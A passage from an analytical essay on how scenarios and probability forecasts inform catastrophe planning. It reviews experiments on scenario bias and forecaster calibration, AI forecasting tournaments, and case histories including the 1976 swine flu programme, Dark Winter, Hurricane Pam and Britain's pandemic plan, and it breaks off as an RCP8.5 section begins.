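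Two of the three experiments measured confidence. Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996) examined the belief that developing more than one scenario prevents overconfidence in any one forecast. Paul Schoemaker had studied confidence in 1993, and Phadnis and colleagues note that the two experiments reached contrary conclusions. Wright and Goodwin's *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* cites Kuhn and Sniezek on the danger that building scenarios makes people too confident in their ability to anticipate the future.

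Wright and Goodwin nevertheless suggest several scenarios with different chains of causes as a possible remedy. The remedy may be weak because, in the usual method as they describe it, a team picks the two groups of uncertainties that seem most important, gives each group two possible outcomes and combines these into four scenarios. If the minister's team picks the weather and the price of seed, its four scenarios may all ignore second-hand machinery, so that even a reader who compares them carefully misses that route. If the scenarios draw only on what the team already believes, the exercise may even strengthen those beliefs.

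Goodwin later tested pairs of opposing scenarios with Dilek Önkal and other colleagues. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people made forecasts based on a given scenario, and some had also seen an opposing one. Seeing the second scenario pushed forecasts further in the direction of the first. It should have made no difference, because the question was what would happen if the first came true. For example, a shopkeeper might forecast 120 sales after reading an optimistic scenario alone, but 130 if she had also read a gloomy one. People were also more confident in their forecasts when they had both scenarios.

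This experiment concerned a scenario's consequences, not its probability, so it bears on *L* in the minister's cost-loss calculation, the loss if the catastrophe happens. Adding a cheerful scenario to the frightening one could lead her officials to overstate the catastrophe's damage, even if it also made them think the catastrophe less likely. The two errors would partly cancel out, but she would not know by how much.

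Goodwin and Önkal also worked on an experiment in which participants decided how much of a product to make. Some received best-case and worst-case scenarios as well as past sales figures. Their production decisions were further from the best available choice than the others' because their sales forecasts were less accurate. They seem to have concentrated on whichever scenario matched the latest figure and discounted the other. For example, if sales vary at random around 100 and last month's figure was 115, the best-case scenario makes that chance rise look like the start of a boom, and a factory manager who believes this will make too much of the product.

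Contrasting scenarios therefore don't reliably correct the bias of a single one, and in some of these experiments they made judgement worse. Tetlock's experts considered many contrasting scenarios, and their total probabilities rose because each scenario gained probability without the others losing enough to offset it. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 100% forces people to weigh the scenarios against each other, as the extra scenarios were meant to encourage them to do. Even then, the proportions can remain distorted, as the foxes showed.

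### From judgements to decisions

Most of these experiments measured what people said shortly after reading or imagining something. They are good evidence that a story can shift a stated belief, but much weaker evidence about what a department will do after three months of meetings, during which the first impression might fade or everyone might start repeating the same story. The participants were often students with no budget to defend and no mistakes to answer for, although the forecasters in Istanbul and Tetlock's experts show that scenarios can sway professionals too.

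It is harder still to tell whether scenarios improve policy, because moving a reader's judgement towards the story can make it more accurate. People often give no thought to a danger they have never pictured. Wright and Goodwin mention Scottish textile producers who saw other Scottish companies as their main competitors when the most serious challenge came from abroad. They also ask whether airlines would have paid to armour their cockpit doors before the attacks of September 11, 2001. If a planner has been treating a 3% risk as zero, a story that raises her estimate to 5% makes her more accurate. If her estimate was already 3%, the same story can do harm by persuading her to support a measure that is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 4%.

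An experiment can get closer to policy by asking participants for a decision. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several conflicting goals, using a decision tool that presented the future either as scenarios or as forecasts. This comparison is fairer than comparing scenarios with nothing, since a minister who rejects a scenario still needs some picture of the future. However, the recommendations were not carried out, so the experiment could not show whether they were good. To learn that, researchers would have to follow real fisheries for years and compare those whose managers used scenarios with similar ones whose managers used forecasts.

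None of these experiments used a story about AI, so their results may not carry over to the AI scenarios of 2025 and 2026. The Istanbul forecasters read a single sentence, while AI 2027 is long and detailed. More detail gives readers a clearer picture to remember, but it also gives sceptics more steps to dispute. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger, and the answer may differ between an engineer who knows the subject and a minister who doesn't.

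The experiments suggest an easy precaution. The minister could ask her forecasters for the probability of the whole class of outcomes before they read the scenario, then ask again afterwards and have them explain any change. A forecaster who raises his estimate from 5% to 8% because the scenario described a route he had overlooked has learned something, and his colleagues can check whether that route is real. If he can only say that the catastrophe is now easier to picture, she should give more weight to the 5%.

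## How often events judged improbable have happened

The minister can rely on her forecasters' 5% only if events they call 5% likely happen about one time in twenty. Since the 1980s, researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of probability forecasts and compared them with what happened. At one end of the range of results, events that political experts called "impossible" happened about one time in seven, while at the other, intelligence analysts were, if anything, too cautious.

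### When experts say "impossible"

The best-known figure comes from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He analysed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts, according to a review of his later book, *Superforecasting*. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (Epstein, 2019) reports that 15% of the events the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and that more than a quarter of those they called certain did not.

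In the basic set-up of *Expert Political Judgment*, an expert rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position. An expert who gave an outcome a 3% chance had to write either 0 or 1, so some of the "impossible" events were probably unlikely ones that the experts had rounded down. But rounding can only partly explain why 15% of the "impossible" events happened. Even if every outcome rated 0 had a true chance of 4%, only about 4% of them would have happened.

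However, one of the three outcomes had to happen, so an outcome picked at random would have happened a third of the time. The events the experts called "impossible" happened less than half as often. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The book showed that the experts had trouble beating people from other fields and simple extrapolations from past rates, but not that they did no better than random guessing.

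National security officials did worse in a much quicker test. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made over 60,000 judgements. Statements they gave a 10% chance of being true were true 32% of the time. Some officials answered in words instead, and the statements they gave a "remote chance", the lowest option, were true 12% of the time. Most questions were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, but the officials were even more overconfident on questions about the future.

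Friedman advises officials who think something unlikely to treat its chance as closer to 40% than to 10%. The advice is sensible for questions like his, but the minister shouldn't apply it to a catastrophe. In part of the survey, Friedman chose at random between a statement and its opposite, so about half of the statements the officials saw there must have been true, whereas most of the disasters in the minister's files will never happen. An overconfident adviser may well put a 1% risk at 10%, and raising that estimate to 40% would make the error worse.

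### Forecasters who had to answer for their numbers

People can do much better when they take time over a forecast and someone checks the result. In the Good Judgment Project, thousands of volunteers made forecasts and received regular scores in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the answer they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. An hour of training cut the overconfidence of forecasters working alone from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0.

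Even so, when these forecasters said they were completely certain, an outcome they had given no chance happened 16% of the time, which is close to the figure for Tetlock's experts. However, the organisers had deliberately left out questions that looked easy, so someone who felt certain about one of the remaining questions had probably overlooked something. The 16% therefore likely overstates how often people who feel certain are wrong on ordinary questions.

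In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts of the Middle East and Africa wrote for intelligence reports between 2005 and 2011. In 94% of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Their main fault was underconfidence, as events they called unlikely happened even less often than they forecast. The correction that best fits their record turns a forecast of 10% into just under 1%. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes scored 2,013 forecasts and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

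A "10% chance" therefore corresponded to an actual frequency of about one in three for Friedman's officials and something like one in a hundred for the Canadian analysts. The comparison is rough, because the officials rushed through a survey, while the analysts chose what to forecast, consulted colleagues and had to defend their numbers to a manager. Mandel and Barnes also excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts as too vague to score, but the analysts still did well when the researchers included those forecasts with rough scores.

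The minister can't correct her advisers' numbers without knowing which group the advisers resemble. She would need their past forecasts to tell, and there may well be no record of them. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are.

### Telling 1% from 3%

The minister's £2 billion programme is worth funding only if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%, so she wants to know whether it is 1% or 3%. The calibration studies are little help because the Canadian analysts' scale had no step between 0 and 10%, and the Good Judgment tournament avoided events that seemed less than 10% likely.

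Small probabilities are also hard to check in principle. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance. If she is right, the chance that none happens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table compares what we would see in this case with what we would see if each event's true chance were 3%.

| Events that happen, out of 100 | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|
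| None | 37% | 5% |
| One | 37% | 15% |
| Two | 18% | 23% |
| Three or more | 8% | 58% |

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance. If three happen, she seems to have put the risk at a third of its true level, but three or more would happen about 8% of the time even if 1% was exactly right. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and accept a forecast that is too low. If the true chance of each event is 3%, two or fewer will still happen about 42% of the time, and her 1% forecasts will look accurate.

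If a forecaster gives each of 500 events a 1% chance, we would expect about 5 to happen if she is right and about 15 if the true chance is 3%. If we reject her estimate when ten or more happen, we would be wrong about 3% of the time in the first case and 7% in the second. But few people make 500 forecasts of rare disasters, and this test requires the events to be unrelated. A hundred forecasts that different banks will fail are closer to a single forecast if one financial crisis would bring most of them down.

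Forecasters also have little incentive to get such numbers right. Tournaments often use the *Brier score*, where lower is better. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 1% chance, someone who says 3% scores only 0.0004 worse on average than someone who says 1%. Friedman's officials improved their average score by 0.017, over forty times as much, after reading a two-minute warning about overconfidence.

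Someone who claims to know that a risk is 1% rather than 3% therefore needs better evidence than a good forecasting record. Such evidence might exist for the crop disease. If 50 similar countries have kept records for 40 years, the minister can count outbreaks over 2,000 country-years, which is enough to tell 1% a year from 3% as long as conditions haven't changed much.

A minister can also test whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a constant 1% annual risk amounts to a 63.4% risk over a century. A forecaster who gives 1% for next year and 1% for the next hundred years either expects the danger to vanish almost at once or has made a mistake. The minister can ask which. For a catastrophe with no precedent, she should treat "1%" and "3%" as much the same answer and look for a measure that is worthwhile at either figure.

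### AI forecasts that have come due

Forecasts about advanced AI have a short track record. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

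The best available test is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, held in 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI results that came about:

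| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are closely related because the same rapid progress in language models produced them all. They are therefore better evidence that the superforecasters made one large mistake, underestimating that progress, than that they made four separate mistakes. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives odds of about 32,000 to one against all four results, but that calculation treats the results as unrelated.

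The experts gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the result is moderate evidence that the experts' view of that question was better. A failure to reach gold would have been much weaker evidence for the superforecasters, because they thought it 97.7% likely and the experts thought it 91.4% likely. The same will be true of a question due in 2030, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the experts' forecast will look much better, but if he hasn't, we will learn very little about which group was right.

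Participants made the opposite error about green technology, expecting more progress than occurred. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Participants also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times the actual amount. Individual participants were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The tournament therefore gives the minister no general reason to raise every small probability.

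The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and how likely they thought disasters were by 2100, so a planner can't use that accuracy to choose between forecasters of catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of 339 experts on AI, economics and policy, and surveys them roughly every month. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This repeats the pattern of 2022 and is a good reason to distrust very low probabilities for further gains on tests, but a weaker reason to distrust low probabilities for an AI catastrophe, which depends on much more than test scores.

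### Disasters that never came

Alarming forecasts also fail. In his 1968 best-seller *The Population Bomb*, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death within a decade. As Epstein recounts, the reasoning looked like simple arithmetic because the population was growing exponentially and the food supply was not. Famines in the 1970s killed far fewer people than Ehrlich predicted, because farmers raised yields much faster than he expected. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrongly predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years.

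These cases show that eminent people can be badly wrong about short timelines, but not how often, since people remember these cases because the predictions were wrong. Suppose experts publish 1,000 alarming forecasts over ten years, each with a 2% chance of coming true. About 20 come true, and a journalist writes a book about the experts whom people ignored. Another journalist writes a book about 20 of the roughly 980 forecasts that didn't come true. Both books could be accurate, but someone who read both still couldn't tell that the chance was 2%.

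A fair count has to start from a list that someone drew up before the outcomes were known. Tournaments provide one, and so did the Canadian intelligence reports, because Mandel and Barnes went through every judgement in them. To do the same for public warnings, a researcher could search a few newspapers for every forecast that a disaster would happen within five years, then score them all, including the forgotten ones.

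People also misremember how wrong individual forecasters were. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock says that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 American presidential election, while the most overconfident gave her 95% to 98%. The best experts therefore gave Donald Trump about a 30% chance, roughly six to fifteen times the chance the most overconfident gave him. An event with a 30% chance is not much of a surprise, though people may remember Trump's victory as one great failure of forecasting.

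Forecasters can also defend a wrong forecast by saying that it nearly came true. Tetlock and colleagues tested how much such excuses matter by rescoring forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage over other forecasters would have grown if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Anyone who gives credit for near misses can therefore change the result by choosing which ones to count.

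### The Year 2000 problem

People sometimes prevent a disaster by acting on the forecast. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s, experts warned that banks, power stations and government offices might fail at the turn of the century. Organisations around the world spent huge sums finding and correcting the faulty code, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures.

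People still disagree about whether the money was well spent. Sceptics point out that some countries, such as Italy, and many small businesses did much less and had no disaster either. If the danger had been as great as the warnings suggested, they argue, those that prepared least should have suffered most.

Defenders of the work reply that programmers found real faults, some of which had already caused trouble when computers handled dates beyond 1999. Late starters often used software that its makers had already corrected, and many relied less on computers. Italy is therefore not a good test of what would have happened if nobody had done anything.

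The quiet new year by itself supports neither side, since we would expect it whether the repairs worked or were unnecessary. The sceptics' comparison is better evidence, but mainly about the less important systems. A small business could wait for its accounts program to fail and then fix it, but a bank that waited might have lost track of its customers' money. Quite possibly the banks were right to pay for thorough repairs and many other organisations paid too much.

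Ehrlich can't use the same defence, because he insisted that it was too late to prevent the famines. But the minister could easily face the same dispute if she switches the country to a resistant crop and no outbreak follows. Before she starts, she could ask her forecasters for the probability of an outbreak if she does nothing and the probability if she goes ahead. She could also keep a few isolated fields of the ordinary crop to find out whether the disease arrives.

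## Emergency plans built on extreme scenarios

In March 1976 the American government decided to vaccinate the whole country against a pandemic that most of its expert advisers thought unlikely. A later health secretary asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to find out how this had happened. Their book, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), reconstructs the decision from official files and interviews. The president was never told how low the experts thought the probability of a pandemic was.

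### The swine flu programme of 1976

The alarm began at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, where a sick recruit went on an overnight hike and died. Tests showed he had a strain of influenza normally confined to pigs. Thirteen men, including him, had fallen ill with it, and blood tests suggested as many as 500 recruits had caught it. Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. But by March, health officials had searched the rest of the country and asked other countries, and had found no other human outbreak.

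On 10 March the committee that advised the government on vaccines met to discuss the virus. Most members seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, though one prominent virologist, Edwin Kilbourne, thought it very likely. They told Neustadt and Fineberg these figures afterwards. At the meeting nobody offered a number, because the members regarded such numbers as personal judgement, not science. The claim then grew stronger as it moved up through the government:

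| March 1976 | Who made the claim | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | Most committee members, privately | 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic |
| 13th | David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), in a memo | "Strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15th | David Mathews, health secretary, in a note to the budget director | Projections are that the virus will kill a million Americans in 1976 |
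| 24th | President Gerald Ford, in public | "Very real possibility" of a dangerous epidemic |

Mathews had also merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Few committee members expected a severe pandemic, because doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed flu, and the virus had been mild when last seen in the 1920s. If the virus had a 2% chance of spreading, and a 2% chance of being as deadly as in 1918 if it did spread, the chance of a pandemic that deadly was one in 2,500.

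When Mathews asked an official for the probability, he was told it was "unknown". He took this to mean that it was at least greater than zero, and thought that no politician could later tell voters he had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%. He was probably right about the voters, but he learned less from "unknown" than he would have from "between 2% and 20%", and he had no way of knowing that most of the experts thought a pandemic unlikely.

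Sencer's memo asked for a single decision to make the vaccine and give it to everyone, although only making it was urgent. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and needed an order within about two weeks, because farmers were about to slaughter the roosters that fertilised the eggs (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). Vaccination could not begin before the summer, so the government had months to decide whether to use the vaccine.

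One committee member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of using it, but the committee never answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected storage because a vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, while flu develops within days and air travellers could carry it across the country. Officials also worried about how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

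Ford wanted to hear from scientists directly, so on 24 March he gathered a group of them at the White House. He asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He then asked for objections and got a long silence. One expert later told Neustadt and Fineberg that he regretted not suggesting they wait until the threat was real. Ford announced the programme that afternoon and asked Congress for $135 million.

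Vaccination began on 1 October, after a long dispute over who would pay if the vaccine harmed someone. More than 40 million people received it in eleven weeks, but the pandemic never came. In November doctors in Minnesota reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, among vaccinated people. By early estimates, vaccinated people had about a one in 105,000 risk of the syndrome, eleven times the risk without vaccination, and a one in 2 million risk of dying from it. For 40 million people, that means about 380 cases and 20 deaths. The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination.

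Sencer lost his job, and many people in Washington remembered the programme as a fiasco. Thirty years later, he and Donald Millar, who had worked on it with him, wrote that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They have a good case if the only alternative was doing nothing. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 people and the programme would have saved half of them. Even if the chance of a pandemic was only 2%, the programme would have saved 500 lives on average, far more than the 20 or so people who died because of it.

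The government could instead have made the vaccine and waited before giving it to people. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest a trigger for vaccination that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Waiting would have saved little money, since Sencer had budgeted about $100 million of his estimated $134 million for the vaccine itself. But it would have prevented almost all the vaccine injuries, because the second outbreak never came.

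Waiting would have been riskier if the virus had returned. Sencer and Millar note that in 1918 several months passed between an early outbreak at an army camp and the widespread outbreaks of late summer, so a quiet spring in 1976 didn't prove the danger was over. Leading sceptics of the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed the vaccinations within two months of a second outbreak. That sounds optimistic, since the actual campaign took eleven weeks to reach about a fifth of the population. However, people would have been more eager to get vaccinated with a pandemic approaching.

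The missing probability also made the program harder to stop. All summer Ford's advisers told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, so months without a single case gave him no reason to change course. If they had said 10% in March, he could have asked in July whether it was still 10%. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that officials have experts argue in probabilities, because experts who give different numbers have to explain why. They expected doctors to refuse, so as a substitute they recommend Alexander's question of what evidence would make officials change their plan, and to what.

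(Sencer and Millar maintain that the CDC deliberately played down 1918 and that a member of the health secretary's staff brought it up. But the second "fact" listed in Sencer's own memo was the link with the 1918 virus, along with the number of Americans it had killed.)

### Dark Winter and the smallpox campaign

On 22 and 23 June 2001, twelve current and former senior officials met at an air force base near Washington to act out the government's response to a smallpox attack. In the exercise, called Dark Winter, terrorists released the virus in shopping malls in Atlanta, Philadelphia and Oklahoma City and infected 3,000 people. By the thirteenth day of the scenario, 16,000 cases had been reported and the vaccine had run out. The exercise's analysts, two of whom had helped design it, concluded that the country was badly prepared and short of vaccine and hospital beds, according to CIDRAP's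 *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response*.

The organisers gave no probability for such an attack. It had never happened, and Lakoff notes in *Unprepared* that its likelihood was difficult if not impossible to assess. He describes the exercise as part of an effort by supporters of stronger biological defences to persuade officials that the threat was serious. That aim is legitimate, but it is also a reason for someone else to check the assumptions.

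The most important assumption was that each infected person would infect ten others. The players didn't know this figure, as Barrett (2006), in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, points out, though briefers told them to expect cases to grow tenfold with each round of infection. Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues (2006), in *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War. In the median outbreak, each of the first cases infected two people, although the figure ranged from 0 to 38. The choice between two and ten makes an enormous difference after a few rounds:

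| People infected by each case | First 3,000 cases lead to | Next round | Round after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |

Both rows assume that nothing slows the disease down, but in real outbreaks officials isolate patients and vaccinate the people around them. Another smallpox exercise, documented by the Center for Health Security (2022), assumed that transmission would slow. Each initial case would infect three people on average, and each of those people would infect an average of 0.25 others, so 3,000 initial cases would lead to 9,000 new cases in the second generation and 2,250 in the third.

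The figure of ten had some basis. The designers drew it from European outbreaks, and many Americans in 2001 had never been vaccinated against smallpox, so the disease might have spread faster than it did in post-war Europe. But Barrett mentions an outbreak in a largely unvaccinated part of Nigeria that spread only modestly.

Barrett also examines the largest of the European outbreaks, in Yugoslavia in 1972, when one traveller's infection led to 174 others. None of the 37 passengers on the traveller's bus or the 21 members of his household caught it. About 71% of the cases were in Kosovo, a poor region with few clinics, where up to 30% of people were unvaccinated. He argues that the exercise left out these social conditions, which had made the outbreak hard to control. The exercise's figure of ten is best treated as a severe case for testing a plan, not as a forecast. The Center for Health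 Security's *Dark Winter* page now describes both the scenario and the modelling inputs as fictional.

In December 2002, President George W. Bush announced a smallpox vaccination campaign. The government planned to offer the vaccine to 10.5 million people, according to Scientific American, in phases starting with health workers who might treat the first victims. Bush said the government had no information that an attack was imminent, and he gave no probability for one.

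There is little evidence that the Dark Winter exercise frightened the government into action. Barrett writes that the participants briefed the vice president and the national security adviser and won support for a national campaign, but his only source is SourceWatch, a website that volunteers can edit. Scientific American reported that the plan was partly based on mock scenarios and mathematical models, and called Dark Winter the gravest of the scenarios. The exercise therefore probably had some influence. But the September 11 attacks, the anthrax letters of that autumn and the preparations for war with Iraq all came between the exercise and the campaign, and they might have led to the same decision without the exercise.

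The exercise gave better support to storing more vaccine, because the players ran out of it. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* estimated that an outbreak of 4,200 cases would require about 9 million doses. The plausible range ran from about 15,000 to 29 million, because officials in past outbreaks had vaccinated very different numbers of people for each case. Stored vaccine doesn't harm anyone. Vaccinating people in advance is a separate decision, as it was in 1976, and has its own risks.

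The smallpox vaccine contains a live virus and historically killed one or two of every million people vaccinated for the first time. Suppose a nurse cares only about her own survival, and the vaccine would protect her completely but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing her. Since smallpox killed about 30% of its victims in the scenario, she should accept the vaccine if her chance of catching the disease is above about one in 300,000. Her threshold would be higher if she could get the vaccine soon after an attack, when it would still give some protection. To decide, she would need at least a rough estimate of her chance of catching smallpox.

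Only about 40,000 civilians volunteered, and no attack came. During the campaign, doctors found cases of heart inflammation among vaccinated people. In 2005 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, concluded that officials had never properly explained why the campaign was necessary. Security officials may have had secret information that justified it. If so, they were asking nurses to accept a known risk without describing the threat to them.

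### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, federal, state and local officials met in Louisiana to plan for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, a slow-moving hurricane pushed water over the levees and flooded New Orleans, stranding a large part of the population and killing tens of thousands. The officials accepted that this could happen because much of the city lies below sea level and a hurricane had flooded parts of it in 1965. They could see that the city should have a plan without knowing the precise probability of such a flood.

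Planners decided to write detailed plans for rescue, shelter and medical care. Carrying out an exercise's recommendations takes buses, drivers, boats and supplies, which cost far more than the exercise and need contracts and funding well before a storm. The planners had not finished their work on transport when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. More than a thousand people died, and thousands waited for days in a sports stadium and a convention centre without enough food or water.

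A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2006 that officials had only partly put the lessons of Pam into practice. During Hurricane Katrina, several levees and floodwalls broke, which the planners had not assumed, but people without cars would have needed transport in either storm. A better scenario would not have provided it, because officials had accepted the scenario they had and still not fully acted on it.

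Lead time worked differently here than with swine flu. Forecasters can give a few days' warning of a hurricane, which is long enough to send out buses but not to find and contract hundreds of drivers. The officials could have waited until a storm approached to decide whether to evacuate, but they needed to arrange the transport months earlier.

### Britain's influenza plan

Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic was at the top of the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The government planned around a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, its term for the worst plausible version of a risk. In this scenario, half the population fell ill and 2.5% of those people died, or about 750,000 people in a population of 60 million. The register placed the likelihood of a pandemic within a broad band, so the planners had some indication of probability, which Ford had lacked.

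The government spent hundreds of millions of pounds on antiviral drugs for influenza and arranged to buy a vaccine once a pandemic began. Its 2011 strategy assumed that officials could do little to stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so they planned mainly to treat the sick, keep services running and deal with many deaths.

A plan for one disease doesn't automatically work for a different disease, even one that kills fewer people. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, far fewer than the 750,000 in the planners' worst case, but the antiviral drugs were useless against it and no vaccine existed for any human coronavirus. Mengesha and colleagues emphasise that the planners did not anticipate how readily people without symptoms would spread it. The government had no system for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and had hardly considered what a national lockdown would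 involve.

The register did include other new infectious diseases, but the planning assumption for them was a much smaller outbreak. In 2016 health officials had held an exercise on MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. They had considered both coronaviruses and very large pandemics, but hadn't planned seriously for a very large coronavirus pandemic.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended that the government stop relying on a single worst case for each risk and assess a wider range of scenarios. It also recommended regular national exercises and the use of *red teams*, groups of outsiders who look for flaws in a plan.

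The government replied in January 2025 and promised a national pandemic exercise, which took place that autumn. According to Mengesha and colleagues, officials also assessed all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities in 2026, using a red team for the first time. These are sensible changes, and checking capabilities should help catch the failure that followed Hurricane Pam. Without another emergency, it is much harder to learn whether the capabilities would be enough.

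There is strong evidence that the influenza plan suited COVID-19 badly, but weaker evidence on how many lives a better plan would have saved. British ministers made many decisions in early 2020 that no earlier plan had forced on them, and a government with good plans may still act too late.

### Judging decisions by how they turned out

The swine flu programme and the smallpox campaign look like overreactions, while New Orleans and Britain look unprepared. People remember these four cases, like Ehrlich's forecast, for what went wrong, so the even split doesn't show how often governments overreact.

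The outcomes are also a poor guide to whether the decisions were good, because a justified precaution against a 10% risk will usually turn out to have been unnecessary. But regardless of what the virus later did, Sencer could have separated the decision to manufacture the vaccine from the decision to give it to people.

Four detailed histories can show how a plan goes wrong and rule out some simple rules. The British plan shows that preparing for the largest disaster doesn't always cover smaller ones, and that stating a likelihood is not enough if the scenario is too narrow. Hurricane Pam shows that officials in New Orleans could believe a scenario and still not fund what it required, which counts against the view that the main difficulty is getting governments to take extreme scenarios seriously.

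In both cases, officials could have prepared early and delayed the response itself until the danger was clearer. In 1976 the government would have done better to store the vaccine and wait before injecting anyone. In Louisiana, where waiting left people without buses, officials could have reserved them before deciding whether to evacuate. Storing vaccine and reserving buses cost money but harm almost nobody if the disaster never comes, whereas mass vaccination and evacuating a city can harm people even then.

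If a virus spreads across a country in three weeks and vaccination takes ten, people have to be vaccinated before anyone can be sure the vaccine is needed. Preparing early can also fail. The British government stockpiled drugs well in advance, but they were the wrong ones. Investing in general capabilities, such as laboratories that can test for any new virus, reduces that problem, though they may be less effective against influenza than a drug made for it.

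A detailed scenario served Louisiana's planners well because they knew roughly which disaster to expect and where. Britain's planners knew that a pandemic was likely at some point, but not which virus would cause it, so the details of influenza misled them. A minister preparing for the crop disease could use a detailed scenario to work out how to deliver resistant seed, but she should also check whether the plan would still work if a different disease arrived.

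To find out which mistake governments make more often, researchers could take every national exercise from one decade, record any stated probability, and check five years later which recommendations officials had funded and which they had used.

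## The RCP8.5 climate scenario

Around 2011, climate scientists adopted RCP8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions, as the extreme case at the top of their range, but over the next decade many people used it as a forecast. In April 2026 the scientists who design the standard climate scenarios left it out of their new set and called emissions that high implausible. A month later President Donald Trump said that the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong.

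### What RCP8.5 assumed

A climate model calculates how the air, oceans and land respond to greenhouse gases, so it needs future amounts of those gases as input. In 2007 the IPCC wanted a set of inputs that covered the range in the published literature. *Scenarios, schmenarios* (2026), a RealClimate blog post by the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt, recounts that the energy and economics specialists had no time to start from scratch. They picked a few "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs, that climate modellers could use quickly, and left the accompanying stories about population, trade and technology for later.

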